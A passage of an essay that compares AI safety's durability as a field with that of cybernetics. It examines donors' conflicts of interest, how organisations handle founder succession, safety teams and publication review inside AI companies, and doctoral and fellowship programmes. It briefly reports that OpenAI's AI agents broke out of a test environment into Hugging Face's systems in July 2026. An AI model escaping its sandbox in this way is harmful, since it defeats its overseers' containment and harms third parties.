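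Smaller funders have opened and closed since then, usually with less upheaval. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Lightcone Commons took over its outstanding applications, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it, starting with about $900,000 of the old fund's money. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 small grants, almost all of them in 2026. Someone who needed $20,000 for a project in 2025 may well have struggled to get it, but by the end of 2026 there were more places to apply than before.

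Funding that donors announce can also fail to arrive. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund thinks the money never materialised. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after publishing its list, because it objected to the researcher's public statements. He had already received a smaller grant from the fund. An organisation backed by a university post or a long-term contract can survive such a loss much more easily than an individual who lives from grant to grant.

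### Donors who own part of what their grantees study

Critics also object that donors with shares in AI companies may not want researchers to find serious faults in those companies. Bass (2026) makes this charge in a post on X about METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. He says that Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures' foundation, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of the portfolio. He argues that METR and many other safety groups ultimately depend on this money, so they cannot afford to let Anthropic fail.

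Bass may be partly right. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Their spokesman refused to name the non-profit. This is unfortunate, because donors who want people to trust their grantees' independence ought to disclose where such a large stake has gone. But Bass goes too far when he says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, because even if he is right about where the shares are, Anthropic would not choose who received the money.

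The conflict of interest can also give investigators a reason to be too hard on a company. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, who spent six days investigating at its offices. Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Coefficient's main donors had invested in OpenAI's main competitor, so a suspicious reader might worry that the investigators would be too hard on OpenAI. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that this happened, but an investigator with no such connection would have been better placed to reassure people.

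Berger has defended the arrangement to the news site Semafor, saying that philanthropy can act faster than government, that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", meaning the labs. He also said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." This is a good argument for having Coefficient, because somebody had to pay for outside scrutiny and the alternative in 2026 might well have been none. But it isn't a reason for so much of that scrutiny to depend on one donor.

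In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures now give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares they get by investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. They do this to avoid having a financial interest in companies that their AI policy work would affect. The rule largely resolves this conflict of interest for new investments, but readers cannot tell from it what happened to the old Anthropic stake.

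Moskovitz's statements are some evidence against the simplest version of the charge. On the day of the listing, he told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and the other frontier labs should slow down. A donor who mainly wanted Anthropic's share price to rise would have been unlikely to say that on that day.

The problem will probably grow as Anthropic's founders and employees start to give. They know the subject well, and many joined the company because they were worried about AI, but they would be paying people to criticise their current or former employer. Among the 13 funders on Manifund's list, Astralis stands out for refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It hopes to give about $100 million in 2026, roughly 5% of the total.

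## Can AI safety outlast its founders?

A field can replace lost funding more easily than it can replace the people its members follow. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of this problem in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. He distinguished three reasons people accept authority: custom, an official's legal right to command, and belief in a leader's exceptional gifts. He called the third kind charismatic authority. A charismatic leader such as a prophet has no salary, term of office or rulebook, and his authority ends when he dies or his followers stop believing in him.

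A movement's followers usually want to carry on without its founder, partly because they believe in the cause and partly because many earn their living from it. Weber argued that a movement lasts only if its followers turn the leader's personal authority into offices and rules, which he called routinisation. Choosing a successor is the hardest step. The leader may name one, the leader's staff may pick one, or the authority may attach to a post, as when a priest's blessing counts because a bishop ordained him, whatever people think of him personally. Weber also expected this process to change the movement, because officials have livelihoods to protect.

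Scientists fit this account only partly. McCulloch and Pitts's results about nerve nets stayed true after both men died. But a founder also has a sense of which problems matter, and can persuade busy people to meet and foundations to give money. Colleagues cannot learn these things from a paper.

### Cybernetics without Wiener and von Foerster

Wiener held no office in cybernetics, and his standing came from having written *Cybernetics*. When he broke with McCulloch's group in 1951, there was therefore no post to which anyone could appoint a replacement.

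The Macy conferences had a chairman and a sponsor, and they continued for three more meetings after the last one Wiener attended. But they had no rules for holding another meeting or choosing another chairman once the Macy Foundation stopped paying.

Von Foerster had much more of a formal position, with a professorship, a laboratory and doctoral students. He retired in 1976, a year after the BCL had closed, and moved to California. There he talked with researchers at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, and second-order cybernetics had a significant influence on family therapy, even though Illinois no longer had a centre for the subject. Krieg writes that von Foerster, more than anyone else, represented the "human face of cybernetics", a role that a university cannot hire someone to fill.

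Umpleby found that American cybernetics programmes "usually did not survive the retirement or death of their founders". The universities had given posts to the founders without committing to the subject. A chemistry department normally replaces a retiring professor with another chemist, but no department had to replace a cybernetician with another cybernetician. Umpleby's own career was a partial exception, since he moved from Illinois to George Washington University, where Dent later wrote his dissertation.

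### MIRI and its founder's changes of mind

Yudkowsky has not left MIRI, but other people run it. Malo Bourgon, its longest-serving team member apart from Yudkowsky, officially became chief executive in June 2023. His predecessor, Nate Soares, became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI said Yudkowsky's appointment reflected "the de facto reality that his views get a large weight". This was unusually candid routinisation, since the board fitted an office to authority that Yudkowsky already had and that the next chair may lack.

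MIRI also shifted to seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

The Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of goal-directed agents, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally "sponsored" the team, and MIRI announced that its members would continue as independent researchers. In August, one of them wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month (abramdemski, 2024).

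MIRI has twice changed direction when Yudkowsky changed his mind, first from speeding up AI to aligning it and then from research to campaigning. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed a recent statement on behalf of MIRI. MIRI could probably manage its daily work without Yudkowsky, but it is much less clear who would decide its purpose.

### Founders who came back

Christiano left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, took over, and MATS's page *Jacob Hilton* lists him as executive director. ARC kept working on the theory of how neural networks function. Christiano returned in 2026, and ARC now lists him as executive director and Hilton as one of its five full-time researchers.

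ARC had also housed a project, led by Beth Barnes, that tested what AI models could do. According to METR's *Updates*, the project announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and it took the name METR that December. METR is now larger than ARC. It lists 25 technical staff and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This is the clearest case of work continuing without the founder whose organization first housed it.

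METR's leadership has been less settled. Emma Abele, who had worked with Barnes since March 2023, became executive director in April 2024, and Barnes moved to head of research. Ten months later Abele went on leave, although METR's page *Emma Abele* still describes her as an adviser and board member. METR's page *Beth Barnes* gives her title as founder and chief executive. Chris Painter, METR's president, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, so Barnes is not its only public representative.

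Both organisations gave the top job to someone else, and both founders later returned to it. There may have been good reasons for this, and ARC in particular seems to have run normally in between. Still, succession will be much harder once the founders are no longer available to return.

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is better evidence of whether AI safety can train students than of whether a centre can outlast its founder. Adam Gleave was a graduate researcher there from 2017 to 2022, and The Org's *Adam Gleave* lists him as chief executive of FAR.AI since January 2023. The Macy conferences hardly ever produced a student of cybernetics who went on to run an organisation devoted to it. But Berkeley, like Illinois before it, has no obligation to replace a founder with someone who works on the same questions. A university can even close a centre while its founder is still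 there, as Oxford did with Bostrom's institute in 2024.

### An institute that survived and a team that left

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. It has probably gone furthest in giving authority to offices rather than to particular people. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its creators, left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head on an interim basis, and Henry de Zoete succeeded Beaumont in August 2026.

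AISI has outlasted the prime minister who set it up and the department that first housed it. The government has scrapped that department, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, however, played a key part in setting up the institute, so he is not an outsider.

Geoffrey Irving's departure from AISI was a harder test. He was its chief scientist and had previously worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. In 2026 he left to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory, experiments and automated research on alignment. Two of his co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from AISI's alignment team, which had run a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project. Resolution expected more of the team to follow. The other founders came from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn.

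The institute and the research both still exist, but the research may no longer be done at the institute. AISI may rebuild its alignment team, or it may put more effort into national security. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presents Beaumont's appointment as a move towards national security. Weber would have recognised that offices can preserve an organisation while its purpose changes.

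Resolution, too, is relying on personal authority at the start. One of its arguments for a new organisation was that its senior scientists' reputations would attract other theorists. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, in divisions whose research directors will have substantial autonomy but report to Irving. If he leaves, one of those directors might be able to take over, whereas the BCL could not count on having a successor.

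### Many organisations or the same few people?

These moves may be a good sign. People can leave because the field has other organisations to go to, and the organisations they leave mostly carry on, whereas someone who left the BCL in 1970 had very few other places to do cybernetics. But the moves may also mean that AI safety has many organisations and few leaders, and that the head of each new one comes from the same small group.

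| Person | Earlier posts | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI; founded ARC; head of safety at the US institute | Head of ARC; OpenAI Foundation board; US government adviser |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI; Google Brain; DeepMind; chief scientist of AISI | Chief scientist of Resolution |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI; led the testing project at ARC | Chief executive of METR |
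| Jacob Hilton | OpenAI; head of ARC | Researcher at ARC |
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer of AISI; adviser to the prime minister |

All five worked at OpenAI. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had hired Barnes there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, sits on ARC's three-person board with Christiano. A METR employee and a Redwood employee recently spent three weeks together testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. Transformer reports that METR has hired people from Coefficient, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and that close friendships and romantic relationships link the Bay Area's safety groups and frontier labs.

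A common origin is not necessarily a weakness. Most of the experimental psychologists who won chairs in Germany had trained in Wundt's laboratory or under his students, which is evidence of success in training successors. The table is less encouraging because it mostly shows the first generation changing jobs. Replacements have often been insiders too, since Bourgon, Abele and de Zoete had all been involved for a long time or from the start.

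Christiano's current posts show the drawbacks of several institutions depending on one person. When the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and its safety committee, he was still a senior technical adviser to the US government. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will take no part in any of the government's model evaluations or in its work on OpenAI. But NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* had described designing and conducting such evaluations as his job. The government lost his help with the work it had hired him to do because OpenAI's board wanted the same expert. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces him that November as head of ARC as well, so a long illness or a serious quarrel would affect several institutions at once.

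Resolution acknowledges that too few experienced researchers are available for founding teams, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting those same people. It does not plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and it admits that this could reduce their opportunities. This is reasonable for an organisation that thinks superintelligence may be a few years away, but it leaves a field without a second generation unless others do the training.

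The optimistic reading fits the staff of these organisations, and the less optimistic one fits their leaders. AI safety could survive losing any one of the people in the table, though perhaps not several of them within a year. It is not clear that American cybernetics could have survived losing von Foerster in 1970.

### Who decides which questions matter

A field may have few leaders and still not depend on their opinions. Yudkowsky's pessimism is a fairly good test of this. His writings drew many of today's prominent researchers into the field, yet most of them did not give up on technical alignment when he did. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold over three years, a period that included MIRI's change of strategy. ChatGPT and the prospect of good jobs surely account for much of that increase, but the pessimism of the field's best-known founder did not prevent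 it.

Research on agent foundations also outlived MIRI's support. In 2026 Resolution listed it among the areas its founders were excited about and might pursue themselves or with other groups. Cybernetics had no comparable organisation to take up a subject when its patron lost interest.

The leaders do not all agree. Irving recalls that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, sketched out a disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving thought, and still thinks, that becoming superhuman might change the model's behaviour in ways the training data could not reveal.

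Other evidence suggests that the field is concentrated among a few people. Transformer quotes researchers who complain that most papers claiming to find "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, come from "a small set of overlapping authors". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed a surge of interest in interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Neither complaint includes a count, and Hendrycks has his own opinions about what researchers should do instead.

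In the cybernetics of the 1950s, Wiener, McCulloch, von Neumann, Bateson and Mead each had authority of their own, and this helped the field to split. So even if AI safety has more authorities than cybernetics did, that would not be enough for it to outlast its founders. They would also need to be working on the same questions and to have successors who could continue the work.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety depends on its founders, although much of this would be easy to do. One could calculate the share of citations in safety papers that go to the twenty most-cited authors, and count how many of those authors entered the field after 2020. The published Macy proceedings would allow a rough comparison with cybernetics. One could also remove the ten best-connected researchers from a map of who writes papers with whom, and see whether the rest stay connected or split into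 separate groups.

The most direct evidence that AI safety can outlast its founders would be organisations that do well for five years under someone who was neither a founder nor an early member. Most AI safety organisations are too young to have had much chance to do this, and the founder of MIRI, the oldest, still chairs its board.

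## Do safety teams inside AI companies protect the field?

No industry ever needed cybernetics under its own name. Factories hired control engineers and telephone companies hired communications engineers, but hardly anyone advertised for a cybernetician. Frontier labs, by contrast, hire people specifically to work on AI safety and pay them out of their own budgets, so those people would still have jobs if Coefficient stopped making grants.

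The safety teams inside AI companies are probably the best reason to expect AI safety to avoid the fate of cybernetics. The strength of that reason depends on how long the companies keep these teams and how freely they let them work.

### What the companies pay for

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

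Olson meant the 3.4% figure as a criticism, since it is a small share of the workforce. But the American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members, and most of them presumably made their living from other work. Four companies now employ about as many people to work on AI safety full-time.

The count is rough and doesn't define a safety job, which could mean alignment research, testing models for dangerous abilities, stopping abuse by users or writing policy. In a September 2025 estimate, the compiler tried to count only technical researchers and arrived at about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The compiler relied partly on published research and said the numbers might be too low. The narrower count matters more for judging whether the field is dispersing, because someone who blocks abusive accounts isn't working on the field's original questions.

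Companies can also offer pay and computing power that universities struggle to match. Transformer estimates that the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary, and that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. But some company employees say they have little more access to these models than academics do.

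Safety teams inside AI companies publish some of their research. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 of the safety papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together, these make up at most about a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers at those conferences, though this count excludes the reports and blog posts in which much safety work appears. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. Its researchers joined or mentored projects led by other people for the rest, so the companies also help to train people they don't employ.

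AI companies have ordinary commercial reasons to pay for some safety work. A model that ignores instructions or leaks a customer's data is hard to sell. A reputation for caution also helps with recruiting, and Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that distrust of OpenAI's leadership might be helping Anthropic attract researchers. AI safety looks more like Shannon's information theory than like cybernetics in that it has paying customers.

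### How long OpenAI's teams lasted

OpenAI employed more than half of the people in Olson's count and has repeatedly reorganised its safety work, so it is a good test of how permanent a company's safety team is.

| Team | Its job | What happened | Where its people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | Closed in May 2024 | Both leaders left; the others joined other research teams |
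| AGI Readiness | Advising on how to prepare for very capable AI | Closed in October 2024 | Its head left; the others joined other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | Closed in early 2026 | Seven staff joined other teams; its leader became chief futurist |
| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Reportedly closed in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | Senior staff in existing teams took over the work |

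OpenAI set up Superalignment in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider, adds that his disagreements with management had gone on for a long time. Both men stayed in the field, Sutskever by founding Safe Superintelligence and Leike by joining Anthropic.

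AGI Readiness ended when its head, Miles Brundage, left. One of his reasons was that he wanted more freedom to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the team had been disbanded, and OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that its staff had new roles. The company presented the change as routine, and it may well have been, since seven people whose job was to promote the company's mission probably did little of the field's research. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, had left the company by August.

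In July 2026, OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after two years in the job. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had made its safety organisation report to a research lead (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). According to 金融界, OpenAI said it made the change because good safety decisions require an understanding of what the models can do, and good research decisions require an understanding of their effects on safety.

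OpenAI's Preparedness team is the most important and most disputed case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which follows a Financial Times report, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Neither side disputes that different people in existing teams now handle the different risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran Preparedness and had joined from Anthropic only in February, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

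The Next Web fairly presents the case for this arrangement, which is that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who sit next to the engineers may find problems sooner. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made the decision, but its written rules for dangerous abilities apparently still worked without a separate team to apply them, which is the sort of routinisation Weber described.

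Hardly anyone seems to have lost a job in these reorganisations, and not every one should be counted as a loss of safety research. But a team makes particular people responsible for a question. When its members join other groups, each gets a new manager with other priorities, and work on the question can gradually stop without anyone deciding to drop it. This would be dispersal inside a single company. OpenAI has closed at least three safety teams since Superalignment started, in less time than many doctorates take.

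### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In late 2025, as Transformer noted at the time, Google DeepMind said it would scale down part of its research on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace step by step how a neural network reaches its answers. The researchers themselves explained that they had found progress towards fully reverse-engineering a model disappointing, and wanted to work on problems where they could measure whether their methods made AI safer.

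The team moved on to other projects, and a university group could have reached the same conclusion. Researchers should be able to give up a method that isn't working. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether managers interfere, but it shows that a specialty's direction can depend a good deal on one company group.

### Review before publication

A company that pays for research can also decide who gets to read it. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that the company still had room then for research with no commercial use. He thought it was probably harder now for researchers to stay insulated from the business.

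Another former employee, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how the work would look, and rarely about whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people took on, because they didn't want to spend a lot of time on work that might not be cleared. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher saying there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

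Even a moderate bias of this kind can distort what outsiders learn. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 100 findings about its models, half of them worrying and half reassuring. Its internal reviewers clear 45 of the reassuring findings for publication but only 25 of the worrying ones. Worrying findings then make up about 36% of what the company publishes instead of 50%, even if every paper is accurate and no researcher is dishonest. Peer review can't correct this, because a conference's reviewers see only the papers that the company submits.

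The testimony is limited, since it comes from a few former staff and concerns only OpenAI. Companies also have good reasons to hold some results back. A paper explaining exactly how a model helped someone plan a cyberattack would be dangerous to publish. But the same department may judge both whether a paper is dangerous and whether it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason led it to hold a paper back.

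### Topics that help to sell a product

Industry kept only the parts of cybernetics it could use, and companies could do the same with AI safety. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it safer and also easier to sell, so a company will want to fund that anyway. Research on whether a model would deceive its makers may give the company only a reason to delay a release.

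Commercial pressure is clearly growing, though it is hard to measure how strongly it affects the choice of topics. The Next Web reports that Altman has told OpenAI's staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open jobs at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The change was presumably deliberate, although mission statements are only loosely binding.

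Anthropic has tried to make its commitment harder to drop. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect most of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders. An outside investor who thought the safety teams were too expensive would find it hard to force the company to close them.

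These arrangements protect the founders' control better than they protect safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may partly reflect how companies write for investors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted in June that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe. Shareholders with few votes can still sell, and a falling share price would hurt employees who own stock.

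### What employees fear and how the companies answer

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates. Some thought researchers would find a way to control such models, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

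Mills doesn't say what share of the staff agree, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, the article suggests that a safety team can know about a danger but lack the authority to act on it. The number of safety researchers at a company is therefore a poor measure of how much protection they provide.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outside researchers could then study the most dangerous systems only if a company invited them in. This would make company teams even more important to the field and their work harder for anyone else to check.

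OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage. It said it had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more time for security. Its alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, so at least one senior safety researcher can say this and keep his job.

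More generally, the companies tell their critics that safety research needs their models. A team that can watch a model during training may notice it learning to cheat long before an outsider could test the finished product. The companies also publish reports on the risks of their systems, and system cards that describe how they tested a new model and what problems they found. Outsiders know much of what they do about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI disclosed it at a security conference.

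Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a B−. For existential safety, which means preventing catastrophes from much more capable AI, their grades were D+, D+ and D. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral judge. Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, based largely on public documents and a survey of the companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That method can reward a company for describing its safety work well. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credits OpenAI for working with a variety of outside testers, who are less likely than a company's own staff to overlook something embarrassing.

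### Which marks of an established field the companies supply

AI companies contribute mainly by providing paid jobs in safety research, and cybernetics had nothing comparable. These jobs last only as long as the employer wants them. A tenured professor can keep studying a question after her dean loses interest, but a company researcher may have to move to another lab, as Leike did. Moving is easier when several labs are hiring, so competition between labs protects safety researchers better than any single company's promises.

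The companies only partly supply some of the other marks. Their researchers mentor newcomers, but a company can stop this whenever it needs them for other work. Their papers give other people problems and methods to teach, though the companies may withhold some work. The safety teams' budgets don't depend on Coefficient, but a crash in AI shares could shrink both those budgets and many donors' fortunes at the same time.

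Safety teams inside AI companies cannot supply the field's standards for judging work. Their members may be excellent judges of one another's research, but outsiders must be able to inspect the standards, and the employer decides what outsiders see. The employer also has a large financial interest in concluding that its models are safe. Somebody outside the companies has to check that conclusion, with enough access to the models to notice when a report omits something.

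## Do degree programmes and institutes give AI safety a permanent home?

People who check an industry's safety claims often work for universities or governments, which are supposed to last and don't depend on the industry's products for income. Cybernetics was never well established in American universities, and its few programmes there closed when their founders left. AI safety has doctoral centres, fellowships, research institutes and agencies in at least two governments. How much protection they offer depends on who could close them and how easily.

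### Degrees in AI safety

Britain has two doctoral centres for safe AI, and the University of Florida is developing a master's degree. The newer British centre, at York, took its first students in 2024. The university's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* calls it the country's first multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to AI safety. The doctorate takes four years. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, pays the fees and a stipend (£19,237 a year for 2025 applicants). Students from computer science, law, philosophy and sociology take courses together and can spend part of the doctorate working in industry.

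York teaches safety much as engineers understand it. Its students work on problems such as how to show that software is still safe when it has kept changing since it was tested. An ambulance service, for example, might use software that decides which calls are most urgent and keeps learning from new ones. The centre's 35 partners include a Welsh ambulance trust, Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems and the air traffic control company NATS, but no frontier lab.

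Some of this work is relevant to the risks that worry the community around MIRI and LessWrong. For example, the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* lists human oversight of increasingly autonomous AI among its research themes. But a student could probably do well there without considering a system that hides its intentions from its developers.

King's College London leads the other British centre, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, with Imperial College London. It too offers a four-year doctorate with UKRI funding, and companies have committed more than £1 million. According to its *PhD programme*, the centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents a system's knowledge and behaviour in an explicit language. If a program follows written rules, a logician can sometimes prove that it will never take a forbidden action. The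 centre accordingly counts a system as safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour".

Frontier models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. They contain no list of rules to check, so proofs of this kind mostly don't apply to them. Symbolic methods could still become important if AI systems write software that other programs can prove correct. For now, though, the London centre mainly trains experts in a kind of AI that few people expect to cause a catastrophe.

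The University of Florida's *Education* describes a two-year master's consisting of three three-course certificates and a final project with a company. The certificates cover the ethics of technology, the foundations of AI safety and the governance of AI. The planned safety courses range from risk assessment to provably safe systems. As described, the degree comes closest to general training in AI safety, but the page gives no start date.

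| Programme | Status | Length | Money | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York, doctorate in safe AI | Running since 2024 | 4 years | UKRI | Partly, through human oversight |
| King's and Imperial, doctorate in safe and trusted AI | Running | 4 years | UKRI and over £1m from industry | Hardly |
| Florida, master's in AI safety | In development | 2 years | Not announced | Probably in part |

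Cambridge has a degree in a related field, a two-year part-time master's in the responsible use of AI. Varsity's *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported that the course would take its first students in October 2021.

Neither British centre's description of its doctorate includes the number of students or the date the funding ends. The end date matters because UKRI normally funds a doctoral centre for a fixed number of yearly intakes and then holds a new competition. A centre that loses may have to stop taking students, however good its research is. Such a degree is therefore more like a long grant than a permanent programme such as the same university's physics degree.

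A student can write a thesis on alignment without a dedicated safety degree, in any computer science department with a professor willing to supervise it, such as Russell at Berkeley. But Russell's chair is in computer science, so his successor may have different interests. Germany's experimental psychologists similarly held chairs in philosophy departments, but they held a far larger share of those chairs than AI safety researchers hold in computer science.

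### How MATS stands in for graduate school

The founding community mostly relies on fellowship programmes to train newcomers. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a full-time course of 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Each fellow joins a research "stream", whose mentors may work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood or ARC. Fellows meet a mentor for at least an hour a week and usually see a research manager weekly. They normally submit a research plan halfway through, and they present their results at the end.

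In the Anthropic stream, staff pitch projects in the first week, and the fellows try some out for about a week before saying which they prefer. Many then get funding to finish the work after the course, and usually become first or joint first author of a paper. Across MATS, promising fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of support, and about 80% of recent applicants got it.

MATS provides free housing, $24,000 worth of computing and a stipend of $19,200. York's doctoral students get a similar figure, in pounds, for a whole year. MATS can therefore be selective. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in summer 2026. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, and mentors ranked those who got through the later stages.

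MATS resembles the phage group's summer course, but many of the phage students had a laboratory to return to, while MATS fellows often have to find a job afterwards.

### How many fellows stay in the field

MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, says the programme has trained more than 527 researchers since 2021 and that 80% of the pre-2025 fellows still work in AI alignment. It doesn't explain how MATS measured this. The programme's home page now gives 75% for everyone who took part before 2026, and that figure also counts work on AI transparency and security. Because the two figures cover different people, the lower one doesn't show that older alumni have been leaving the field.

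An earlier figure comes from a 2024 survey by MATS of the alumni of its first four programmes. It received 72 replies, from 46% of the alumni. Of those who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% in jobs or internships and 29% independently). These percentages imply about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the alumni who did not reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were.

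Chris Clay avoided the problem of missing replies by looking people up. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and finds that about 80% of alumni are still in AI safety. Clay calls this result preliminary, but it makes the MATS figure more believable. More than a tenth of the people in the dataset had gone on to another fellowship, so the result doesn't mean that 80% have settled jobs.

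These figures also don't show how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit, counts MATS among the most transparent programmes but criticises its survey for having no comparison group. The survey's question about the programme's effect on alumni also puts "possibly" and "probably" in one category.

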